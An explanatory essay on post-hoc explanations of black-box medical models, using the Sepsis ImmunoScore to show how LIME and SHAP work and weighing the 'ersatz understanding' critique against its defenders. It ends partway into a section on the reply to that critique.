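# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models in health care and the problem of ersatz understanding

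## What a post-hoc explanation is and how it is computed

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a predictive model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Developers attach such explanations to black-box models, which are too large or complex for people to follow from input to output. In medicine, the output might be a patient's risk of a serious illness, and the explanation might be a short list of the findings that raised or lowered that risk. In 2021, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen argued in the journal *Science* that this practice gives users only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model. Judging that criticism, or the replies to it, requires knowing what the methods compute.

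### A sepsis test and the list that comes with it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills quickly and looks like many other illnesses, so hospitals want to detect it early. The FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore for patients whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. The software takes up to 22 values from the patient's record, including age, blood pressure, respiratory rate and lactate (a substance that tends to build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen). It returns a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories.

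The score comes from a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose answers the software averages. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the patient that anyone can read. According to *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's technical summary from the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, this forest has 1,000 trees, and a second statistical model rescales their average.

The black box's complexity does seem to improve its predictions. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) ran it on 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals. Its area under the curve for sepsis was 0.82, meaning it would rank a patient with sepsis above a patient without in about 82% of random pairs. SOFA, a standard clinical score of organ failure, scored 0.72. (The first author and several others work for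 Prenosis, the manufacturer.) But a doctor can add up a SOFA score by hand and see where the points came from, which is impossible with a model made of a thousand trees.

So the software adds an explanation. The FDA's summary includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92, in the highest category. The screen lists seven values as parameters that increase the risk, including a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and four as parameters that decrease it. One of these four is a white-cell count of 11.5, which seems odd at first, because 11.5 is slightly above the usual normal range and doctors associate high counts with infection. Whether this should make a doctor trust the score less depends on what "decrease" means here, since the word has a technical sense.

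Clinicians have several reasons for wanting such a list. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, report that clinicians want to check whether a model relies on appropriate findings, and that they also have to account for their decisions to colleagues and patients. Researchers hope to learn something new from the patterns a model has found. As an example of an inappropriate input, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID would look accurate in testing but fail on new patients. Its predictions would reveal very little about the problem, but a list of influential inputs would show "patient ID" at the top. Markus and colleagues caution that explanations cannot guarantee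 that a model is fair or robust, and in 2020 they still saw no proof of the benefits in practice.

Lawmakers have approached explanations from the perspective of the person affected by a decision. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, describe a dispute among scholars over whether the European Union's data protection regulation contains a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They also cite Canada's 2022 Bill C-27, which proposed that organizations give people on request "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". A list like the one on the sepsis screen appears to provide these reasons or factors.

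### The disease, the model and the stand-in

Babic and Cohen separate three functions that people easily run together. The first, g, is the true relation between a patient's findings and the disease. Nobody knows g. The second, f, is the black box, which developers fit to the records of past patients as an estimate of g. The third, h, is a surrogate model, a simple function that somebody fits to the outputs of f and offers as its explanation. The actual diagnoses of actual patients play no part in fitting h; its only target is f. (Ribeiro and colleagues write g for the surrogate, which is confusing for anyone who reads the two papers side by side.)

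There are therefore two gaps, one between f and g and one between h and f, and a clinician treating a patient usually cares about g. Suppose the explanation lists a low sodium reading as protective, and the clinician finds this absurd. h may misdescribe f, f may have learned a mistake from its data, or low sodium may really be protective in such patients and the clinician did not know it. The clinician cannot tell which from the explanation alone, and only the second possibility is a reason to trust the model less.

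If f is itself simple, h is unnecessary. An interpretable model is one in which people can read the function that makes the prediction. Babic and Cohen give a deliberately naive example in which a person's height in centimeters is 15 plus 1.1 times their weight in pounds, so someone who weighs 145 pounds should be 174.5 cm tall. Interpretability comes in degrees and depends on the reader, since a statistician can read a logistic regression but most other people cannot. Post-hoc explanation is not a degree of interpretability, because the black box still makes the predictions and a second, readable model is added alongside it. The second model cannot match the black box everywhere, because the two would then be the same function and the black box would be unnecessary.

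Fidelity is how closely h's predictions match f's outputs. Faithfulness is a stronger property, which is how well an explanation describes the process by which the model reached its output. Many writers use the words interchangeably. Markus and colleagues do, and when Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" they mean that it matches the model's behavior near one case. But an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. For example, a black box might compute risk from lactate in a hospital where patients with high lactate nearly always have high creatinine as well. A surrogate that uses only creatinine could reproduce almost every output there, giving it excellent fidelity, but it would be wrong about what f does with its inputs.

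Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. Local fidelity is much easier to achieve because, as *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) explains geometrically, a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. An explanation that is accurate for one patient may therefore be false for the next, even though f has not changed.

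The same three authors distinguish explaining an output from justifying it, a distinction they take from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what produced a decision, and a normative reason counts in favor of the decision, whatever produced it. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic purely out of habit, and the patient's bacterial infection still justifies the prescription. A model has no motives, so the nearest thing to a motivating reason is whatever in f generated the output. "The score rose because lactate was high" is an attempt to explain the output. "Most patients with scores like this one did have sepsis, and early treatment helps them" would, if true, justify acting on the score, but it doesn't describe how f works.

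Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues link the two by defining trust in a prediction as trusting it enough to take some action based on it. In a hospital, the two often diverge. A doctor who doubts a score may follow it because the protocol requires it, and one who believes it may hold back because a senior colleague disagrees. Patients benefit from appropriate reliance, which means following the system's output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes doctors trust every output slightly more doesn't make their reliance more appropriate, and may do harm. The FDA's order lists overreliance on the device as a risk to health.

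### LIME

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and it is the plainest example of a surrogate at work. "Model-agnostic" means that the method treats f as a sealed box. All it requires is the ability to put a case in and read the output. For a single patient x it runs like this:

1. Rewrite the case in terms a person can read, usually a string of ones and zeros for findings that are present or absent. (For a text the units are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.)
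2. Perturb it. Generate a large number of variants of the patient by switching off random selections of the findings that are present.
3. Translate each variant back into a full input z, run it through f and record the output f(z).
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the real patient, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. Here D is some measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
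5. Fit a simple model h to the weighted variants, with the outputs of f as the values to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues use a linear model with at most K non-zero coefficients.

The coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's own illustration a model predicts flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Formally, LIME chooses

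$$\underset{h \in H}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; L(f, h, \pi_x) + \Omega(h)$$

where H is a class of candidate simple models, L is the misfit between h and f in the neighborhood of x, and Ω(h) is a penalty for complexity. With squared error, L is the sum over all variants of $\pi_x(z)\,[f(z) - h(z')]^2$, where z′ is the variant in its ones-and-zeros form. The two terms pull against each other. More coefficients reduce the misfit and make the result harder to read.

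Explanations are quick to compute. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, the same number as in the sepsis test, in under three seconds on a laptop. But the formula leaves many choices to the analyst. Babic and Cohen note that squared error is convenient but absolute error would also do, and no theorem establishes which is right. The same is true of Ω and the weighting. The class H may be the hardest choice, because a model can be readable without being linear, and linear without being readable; they point to survival models that are linear in form and can have millions of features. The analyst also has to choose K, σ and the number of variants, and decide what "absent" means. The meaning is clear for a word in a text but unclear for lactate, since everybody has some. The analyst has to choose a stand-in value, perhaps a normal reading,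 and the coefficients depend on it.

Two competent analysts could therefore give a doctor different lists for the same patient and the same f without either making an error. Even a single analyst may get different lists from one run to the next, because the variants are random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method fairly robust to this kind of noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook.

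Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two further limits. First, the terms used in an explanation cannot express some model behavior. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if f curves sharply even near the patient, there may be no linear h that fits it. They suggested measuring how well h fits f on the variants and showing the user the result.

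Still, a rough surrogate can be very useful to someone who can follow it up. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers. The developers needed the surrogate only to find out where to look, because they could then check the data. A clinician with one patient and one list of features generally can't make that check.

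### SHAP and the reference case

Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods have the same form. Each method gives every input a number, called a feature attribution, for its share in the output, and these numbers add up, at least roughly, to the output. Their own method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is one way to choose these numbers, and the sepsis screen uses it.

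The answer comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint result among the players. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice has the better passenger rating. If she calls the car first, it costs 10 dollars, and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob calls first, it costs 15, and adding Alice costs 5. Alice adds 10 in one order and 5 in the other, so her share is the average, 7.50. Bob's is 12.50, and together they cover the fare of 20. In SHAP the inputs are the players and the prediction is the fare:

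$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Big]$$

F is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out input i. The bracket is the change in the output from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the output from adding i, over every order in which one could reveal the inputs to the model.

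Most models, however, cannot run with only some of their inputs. Lundberg and Lee therefore average f over values that the missing inputs might have taken. This yields the average prediction, called the base value, when every input is missing, and f(x) when none is. The attributions sum to the difference between f(x) and the base value, so each one is relative to a reference case.

According to the FDA's description, as reproduced by Innolitics, the ImmunoScore's base value is the mean score in the training data. Those data came from 2,366 patients for whom a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which partly explains the odd entry on the sample screen. A white-cell count of 11.5 is high for a healthy adult, but it may well be ordinary among people with suspected infections. A doctor can take the entry to mean that the count lowered the score relative to the average for such patients. It would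 be a mistake to read it as a sign of health or as proof that the model is broken.

An attribution depends on the reference group, and this is easiest to see in a linear model with independent inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution in such a model reduces to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference average. If a model's coefficient is 0.05 per unit of lactate and a patient's lactate is 4, lactate contributes 0.15 to the risk against a reference group that averages 1. For the same model and patient, it contributes 0.05 against a sicker group that averages 3.

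A theorem supports SHAP. Lundberg and Lee set three conditions, and only the Shapley values meet all of them. The attributions must add up exactly to the prediction, a missing input must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input makes at least as large a difference as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME with its usual settings does not meet all three, and *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) treats the exact division of the difference as the property that sets SHAP apart. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that the explanation has to be a sum and does not show that a sum describes f well. It also assumes some way of filling in missing inputs. One can draw them from patients who resemble this one in the known respects, or draw them as if all inputs were independent. Treating the inputs as independent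 is simpler but can produce patients who could not exist.

LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee prove that a LIME-style regression with one particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty returns the Shapley values, so SHAP can also count as a surrogate h that agrees with f exactly at the patient in question. In practice, both methods give estimates. Twenty-two inputs have about 4.2 million subsets, so the ImmunoScore software estimates each value from 100 rounds of random sampling with a fixed seed. The fixed seed makes the sampling repeatable but does not make the estimate more accurate.

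### Two methods that probe the model directly

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, typically as a colored overlay on an X-ray or a scan. Some methods calculate, for each pixel, how fast the output of f changes as the pixel's brightness changes. Others cover one patch of the image after another and record how far the output drops. Both kinds work on f directly and need no surrogate, although one can also overlay LIME's coefficients on an image to get a similar picture. Saliency maps are hard to interpret because a pixel means nothing in isolation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, although they defend explanations overall. When a map highlights the kidney, the doctor recognizes a kidney but cannot tell whether the model responded to its shape or to something spurious in the same place. They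 think explanations work better for health records, since a highlighted body mass index or glucose reading has a plain meaning.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. On the sepsis test the line between "high" and "very high" is 87.2, so for the patient who scored 92 the method would search for the smallest change to the record that brings the score below that line. It runs each candidate through f itself rather than a surrogate, so the resulting statement is true of f. Somebody still has to decide how to compare a small change in temperature with a small change in sodium, and whether age may vary, and there are often many equally small changes to choose from. Some statements have the form of a counterfactual but have not been checked against f. Babic and colleagues describe a rejected loan applicant who is told that he would have received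 the loan if his income had been some percentage higher, where the lender has read this off the coefficients of a surrogate. The statement is true of the surrogate h but may not hold for f, which a single query to f would settle.

### Three different models with the same explanation

In an invented example, a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure has a predicted risk of 0.7, and a reference patient with neither finding has a predicted risk of 0.1. Three black-box models all give these two predictions. Model A adds 0.6 to the reference risk only if both findings are present, model B adds 0.3 for each finding, and model C adds 0.6 if at least one is present.

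| Findings present | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High lactate only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With two findings, there are two orders to average over. In model A, lactate adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which averages to 0.3. In model B, it adds 0.3 in either order. In model C, it adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which again averages to 0.3. The two findings are interchangeable in each model, so blood pressure also gets 0.3. All three models therefore have the same Shapley values, base value and total, so a SHAP display would look identical for each.

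A linear surrogate does hardly better. Fitted to the four combinations with equal weights, it has slopes of 0.3 and 0.3 for all three models. The R², which is the share of the variation in f's outputs that the fit explains, is 2/3 for model A, 1 for model B and 2/3 for model C. A doctor could learn from it that B is additive and the other two are not, but could not tell A from C. LIME's weighting by closeness recovers part of the difference. If each missing finding halves a combination's weight, both slopes become 0.4 for model A, 0.3 for model B and 0.2 for model C. But a doctor would have to know the weights to interpret these slopes.

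If only the blood pressure is corrected and the lactate stays high, the predicted risk falls to 0.1 in model A, where the alarm disappears, falls to 0.4 in model B, and stays at 0.7 in model C. A single counterfactual query to f reveals this difference between the models, which the attributions do not show.

The attributions are correct because they divide the 0.6 between the two findings exactly as the theorem prescribes. This case therefore differs from the failures that researchers have measured in these methods on real models. From "0.3 and 0.3" a clinician may conclude that the two findings together account for the difference between this patient's score and the reference patient's, and that neither should be credited with more of it than the other. The clinician may not conclude that normal blood pressure would have lowered the score by 0.3. That is true of model B, but the clinician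 cannot tell from the list whether the model is B or one of the other two.

Even the counterfactual figures are changes in the model's output, not treatment effects. "Correcting" the blood pressure here means typing a normal value into the record and running f again. A clinician would have to give the patient fluids or drugs, which may raise the pressure without affecting the infection. Model A's prediction would then fall from 0.7 to 0.1 even though the patient was about as ill as before. Cinà and colleagues write that explanation techniques generally do not provide evidence of causal effects, and that they describe causes only if the model itself is causal. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* gives the same warning about its own SHAP values. The FDA requires the labeling of this type of sepsis software to state that the device is not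 for monitoring a patient's response to treatment.

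## The case that post-hoc explanations give only a false sense of understanding

The sepsis software lists the values that contributed to its score, and a doctor who reads both will probably feel better informed than one who sees only the score. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that this feeling is largely mistaken. They did not want regulators to make explainability a condition for selling a medical device, but their argument is about understanding, so it applies to any clinician who reads such a list, whatever the law requires.

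### The argument step by step

With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. The black box f produces the output that the clinician receives. The surrogate h plays no part in producing it.
2. h only approximates f, often only near one case.
3. So the reasons that h supplies need not be the actual reasons for the output, or have any causal connection to it.
4. To understand an output is to know what in f produced it.
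5. So reading h does little for anyone's understanding of f.
6. People who read h nevertheless come away believing that they understand f better.

Someone in the condition described in steps 5 and 6 has ersatz understanding. Babic and colleagues state every step except the fourth, which they assume when they equate understanding with revealing the black box's inner workings.

For surrogate methods, the first two steps are true by construction. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, adds that the explanation does not reveal the data behind the black box either, so it cannot show a doctor whether f learned from patients like theirs. The wording of the third step, "need not be", is compatible with h being right most of the time. The conclusion "does little for understanding" therefore requires knowing how often h's reasons are wrong.

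A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on that number. With an interpretable model, the same function makes the prediction and explains it, so an expert can check the explanations before the hospital uses the model on patients. Babic and colleagues point out that post-hoc explanations come with no guarantee of accuracy. A clinician who happens to receive an accurate list therefore has a true belief about f, but no good reason for holding it.

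The sixth step is a claim about psychology, and the article cites no experiment for it.

Babic and colleagues exempt research from their criticism. A scientist can fit many different approximations to a black box, take a hypothesis from each and test it. Errors in some of the approximations matter little, because the tests will expose them. The developers who used LIME on their newsgroup classifier worked this way, but a doctor at the bedside usually cannot.

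### When the surrogate and the model disagree

A surrogate lacks fidelity if its outputs differ from those of the black-box model f. If it gives the same outputs as f but computes them differently, it lacks only faithfulness. The critics often treat these as the same problem.

Rudin (2018) makes the bluntest argument for an output gap in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. She argues that users who can't know whether a given explanation is correct can't know whether to trust the explanation or the black box. She would rather have a readable model from the start.

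The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for a surrogate meant to cover every patient. But a local surrogate can match the black box f exactly for one patient without being equal to f, and SHAP's numbers do this by design. The point about the 90% is weaker. Anyone who has both models can run them for a given patient and check whether their outputs agree, and a manufacturer could withhold the explanation whenever they don't. A bad explanation is also not by itself a reason to distrust the black box, because people can measure its accuracy on patients with known diagnoses.

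Output gaps can still do harm when somebody acts on an explanation. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that admits students by algorithm, using only their score on the LSAT entrance test (maximum 180) and their undergraduate grade average (maximum 4.0). In their made-up data on 150 students, the admissible ones average 168 and 3.7 and the inadmissible ones 162 and 3.3, with some overlap. A straight line through the plot sorts 141 of the students correctly, and a small neural network, which draws a curve, sorts 144 correctly.

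The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that almost touches the curve around a score of 165 and an average of 3.6. Near that point, the line and the curve give the same decision for almost every applicant. At a score of 175, however, the minimum grade average is about 3.0 according to the line but about 3.4 according to the network. An applicant with a score of 175 and an average of 3.2 who relied on the line would expect a place and not get one.

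Babic and Cohen concede that LIME would not make this mistake, because it fits a new line for each applicant. A line fitted close to the applicant with 175 should put the requirement near the true 3.4. This concession is large because the example's most striking number comes from using a line far from where it was accurate.

However, refitting doesn't help someone who is planning a big change. Suppose an applicant has an LSAT score of 165 and a GPA of 3.2. If her line passes through 3.6 at a score of 165 and 3.0 at 175, each extra LSAT point makes up for 0.06 of a grade point, so by that line she needs about seven more points. She studies for a year and scores 175, but the network rejects her again because the curve is at 3.4 there, above her 3.2. The line was accurate for her old record, but her higher score took her outside the region where it held.

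According to Babic and Cohen, refitting makes things worse. In their example, one line wrongly admits an applicant with a score of 170. A second line correctly rejects her, but wrongly admits some applicants at the other end of the plot. Two rejected applicants who compared their explanations would find that neither line accounts for both rejections. Babic and Cohen compare this to a person who tells a date that they never go out with men under six feet tall, then a month later is seeing a man who is five foot eight. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that software has intentions.

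The comparison depends on how the school words its explanation. "I never date men under six feet" is a general rule, so a single counterexample refutes it. "For records close to yours, one LSAT point is worth about 0.06 of a grade point" describes one part of a curve, and a different figure for another part doesn't contradict it. The charge of insincerity is fair when the school leaves out "for records close to yours". A clinician may thus believe a local explanation about this patient and very similar ones, but shouldn't remember it as a general rule about respiratory rates. How similar the patients must be depends on settings such as LIME's σ, which a list of coefficients doesn't show.

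The law-school example also applies only partly to medicine. The applicant wants to change the output of f because that output determines whether she gets in, whereas a patient wants to get well. The same problem does arise in medicine when the output determines what treatment a patient receives, for example when a hospital ranks people for a transplant by their predicted urgency.

### The right output for the wrong reason

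An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in all such data, and that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. The race term in ProPublica's model may have captured nonlinear effects of age and criminal history. An explanation based on race could then match COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS did not use race.

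The same thing could happen in the earlier hospital example, where f uses lactate and the surrogate uses creatinine. A doctor sees creatinine at the top of the list. She knows that this patient's creatinine has been high for years because of old kidney disease, so she discounts the score. Her reasoning would be sensible if f used creatinine, but f uses lactate, and the patient's lactate is dangerously high. The surrogate matched f on this patient and still led the doctor to overrule a correct warning.

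High creatinine is a good reason to worry about sepsis, since it can mean that the kidneys are failing, but it isn't what raised this patient's score. In Babic and Cohen's terms, the surrogate has supplied a normative reason in place of the motivating one.

Babic and Cohen illustrate this with a court clerk. A defendant who has been refused parole asks why, and the clerk looks through that morning's cases. Everyone who got parole had passed a high-school equivalency exam in prison and the defendant had not, so the clerk gives this as the reason. But the clerk has only found a pattern. Everyone who got parole might also have been wearing a blue T-shirt, and Babic and Cohen claim that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish the exam explanation from the T-shirt explanation.

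As a description of LIME, this goes too far. The clerk has only the morning's decisions to work with, whereas LIME can put new cases to the judge. It can change the T-shirt, leave everything else alone and record what happens. If f ignores T-shirts, nothing happens, and the coefficient should come out close to zero. SHAP gives a similar result if it fills in missing inputs as though they were independent. An unused input can take credit for the one it accompanies when SHAP fills in missing inputs from similar real patients, or when somebody fits a surrogate only to existing records, as ProPublica did. The clerk is a fair picture of those procedures. (LIME pays for this by testing f on some impossible patients, where its behavior may reveal little about real ones.)

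Still, running a model on new cases doesn't show how the inputs combine if the method then averages the results into one number per input. The three invented models share a SHAP display that matches each model's output for the patient, but their predictions diverge when someone enters a normal blood pressure.

Differences in how f and its surrogate h work matter to clinicians mainly because they lead to different scores for unusual patients. Someone with high lactate and normal creatinine, perhaps just after a seizure, would get a high score from f and a low one from h, the creatinine surrogate. If h and f agreed on every conceivable patient, differences in their inner workings could not change anybody's score.

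### Why the actual reason might matter

Some legal scholars doubt that people need the actual reason for a decision. Gillian Hadfield, whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that a bank may justify refusing a loan with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if the bank doesn't know what drove its model. Mathilde Cohen similarly argues that the law rarely requires judges to disclose what really moved them, provided that the reasons they state would justify the decision.

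Babic and Cohen answer with an example of two navy pilots who fly one behind the other. The pilot behind must know why the leader slows down. Suppose the leader slowed because of thick cloud, but says that the distance between the aircraft had grown too large. At the next bank of cloud the leader will slow down, the pilot behind won't, and they may collide. Both reasons would justify slowing down, but only the actual one lets the pilot behind predict what the leader will do. Babic and Cohen also think that we can reasonably ask more of models than of judges. Judges may not know their own motives, so a demand for complete sincerity would be impossible for them to meet, but a developer can meet it by choosing an interpretable model.

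A doctor has to decide whether to overrule the software's score. Unlike the pilot behind, she doesn't have to make a prediction, because the software will compute the next patient's score. Her decision depends on whether the score rests on a finding that she has grounds to discount, such as the creatinine of a patient with old kidney disease. A normative reason doesn't help her determine this, so the pilots' lesson also applies at the bedside, though for a different reason.

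The actual reason also matters after something has gone wrong. Babic and Cohen imagine a patient who gets a low rank for a kidney, with an explanation that lists age and gender. A civil society group condemns the algorithm as sexist, although the reliance on gender may exist only in the surrogate. Babic and colleagues raise a similar problem for accountability, because an investigator who tries to retrace the steps to a medical error will get rationales that only approximate the function that produced the error. Many systems also consist of several black boxes, so the investigator would have to combine several partial explanations. This is a good objection to treating h as a record of the decision. It is less persuasive if the investigator can rerun f on altered inputs, and so can test the explanation as the researchers whom Babic and colleagues exempt do.

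### Methods that fit no surrogate

Babic and Cohen limit their criticism to LIME and its counterparts. The scope of the *Science* article is less clear. Babic and colleagues define explainable AI as fitting a readable function h to the outputs of a black box f, but then mention heat maps and counterfactual explanations as other possibilities, and neither needs a readable function. Covering part of an X-ray, for example, is an experiment on f itself, so the result is causally connected to the output in the ordinary sense. The argument that h merely approximates f doesn't apply when there is no h.

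CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on causality in health care, also separates methods by whether they support causal claims about the model. The tool ReX highlights features that are sufficient to cause the model's classification, while SHAP and LIME give attributions or approximations that people should not interpret causally. So the claim that explanations need not be causally related to the output is true of only some methods.

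Rudin points out that saliency maps show where in an image the relevant information is, but not what the model does with it. In her example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute in the same picture. She complains that researchers tend to show maps only for the correct label, which hides the problem. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of lung may conclude that the patch affected the output, but not that the model detected pneumonia there, because the map for "no pneumonia" might highlight the same patch.

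Counterfactual queries are better, since they return f's own output for a specific input. Babic and colleagues come close to recommending them when they suggest that users should be free to request outputs for varied inputs, which is how one gets a counterfactual explanation. Babic and Cohen say they are not opposed to this in principle and credit it with limited benefits.

### One patient and many patients

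Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make an argument that applies to every explanation method, because it concerns the person reading the explanation. In Cinà and colleagues' summary, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful in general, but not for the individual patient, because clinicians too often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and have to fall back on unsupported intuition.

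In practice, this intuition probably amounts to asking whether the list resembles what a good doctor would have considered. That compares the explanation with the clinician's beliefs about the disease, not with how the model works. A model can be wrong about a patient when its list matches the textbook, and right when its list looks odd, for example because a slightly raised white-cell count is listed as lowering the risk. A clinician who trusts the textbook list more and the odd one less would then gain confidence in the wrong prediction and lose confidence in the correct one.

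Post-hoc explanations are more useful across many patients than for a single one, because a developer can count how often a pattern appears. If the saliency maps for a chest X-ray model highlight a corner of the image in a third of all cases, someone should investigate, even if no single map is reliable.

Cinà and colleagues resist the sharp division between one patient and many. They argue that entries in a health record have plain meanings, and that clinicians can report strange explanations, so individual explanations help to monitor the whole system. The point about monitoring seems right. They also compare an explanation to one test among several, since doctors are used to weighing conflicting results, as when a CT scan may suggest an infection but the blood markers don't. This comparison is less convincing, because researchers can measure how often CT scans mislead by checking them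 against confirmed diagnoses. Explanations have no obvious truth to check against, which Cinà and colleagues themselves call a barrier. Plain meanings don't guarantee understanding either, since the three invented models share a list of clear terms.

### Instability, storytelling and lost accuracy

Babic and colleagues also argue that explanations may be unstable. Similar inputs should ordinarily get similar explanations, but changing a few pixels can produce a very different one, and even experts may be unable to justify the difference. A doctor who noticed this would have good reason to question the device. But f may itself change sharply between two nearly identical images, and in that case an explanation that stayed the same would be misleading.

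Critics also charge that explanations feed the narrative fallacy, the habit of joining separate facts into a story that seems to account for them. A doctor who reads on the sepsis screen that fast breathing and low blood pressure raised the risk may see a patient going into septic shock and feel that the software has confirmed it, when it has only reported two contributions to a score. Babic and colleagues add that simple rationales can make people overconfident, especially people who reason badly with probabilities or defer too readily to machines. As evidence of the danger in medicine, they cite the long history of medical reversals, in which doctors discovered that an established practice had never worked. That history shows that doctors can believe a plausible story for years, but the reversals didn't involve AI explanations, so they can't show that a list of influential inputs makes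 the habit worse. *Trust and accuracy*, an article from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research institute in Toronto, reports a more relevant finding. It says Ghassemi's research suggests that people perceive explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. This finding is about trust, however, and people can trust a device without believing that they understand it.

The last charge is that requiring explanations may reduce accuracy. If regulators allow only models whose predictions somebody can explain with reasonable fidelity, they may exclude highly nonlinear models, which are harder to approximate. Babic and colleagues expect little loss where the data are well structured and the inputs few and meaningful, but they worry more about images and genetic sequences. The charge applies only if regulators demand fidelity over a fairly large region, since almost any smooth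 model has a good approximation very close to one patient. If they demand less, they will get explanations of little value, which stop being accurate as soon as the patient's data change a little. Regulators therefore face a dilemma between accepting such explanations and possibly keeping the best models off the market.

### Whether an imperfect explanation can still give understanding

The main argument depends on its fourth step, that understanding an output means knowing what in f produced it. Without this step, the argument would show that h is imperfect but not that h fails to provide understanding.

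Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong covers two different faults. An explanation can be false, as when it lists creatinine but the model used lactate, or it can be true but incomplete, as when it gives 0.3 to lactate and 0.3 to blood pressure without showing how the two combine. Rudin treats omissions as a serious fault too, and sometimes they are, as with the husky and the flute. But every usable explanation leaves something out. A complete account of a forest of 1,000 trees would be the 1,000 trees, which the doctor already couldn't follow. If incompleteness ruled out understanding, nobody could understand a complicated thing from a description shorter than the thing itself.

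Falsehood is a more serious problem, but an explanation can be more or less false. The sample sepsis patient had a respiratory rate of 63, which the screen listed among the values that raised the risk. A doctor might suspect that someone had typed 63 instead of 36, count the patient's breaths, correct the entry and run the score again. She would be relying on the explanation to tell that this input mattered and that correcting it would probably lower the score. Her belief could be true even if the attribution were off by a third, and it would improve her decision. She still wouldn't understand the output by the standard of the fourth step, because she wouldn't know what the trees did with the number. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) think this kind of help is worth having. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, they grant that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet"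 for the black-box problem, but conclude that they remain a useful way of addressing it.

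## The case that an approximation can give real understanding

In a paper published in the *Hastings Center Report* in February 2026, Hatherley and colleagues accept much of the critics' description of these methods, including that a post-hoc explanation only approximates what the black box does. They argue that a doctor can still benefit from one. It can improve her functional understanding, which is her ability to predict how the output changes with the inputs without knowing the process in between. It can also make the doctor and the software more accurate as a team, and help her justify the decisions she makes using the software.

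### Several problems under one name

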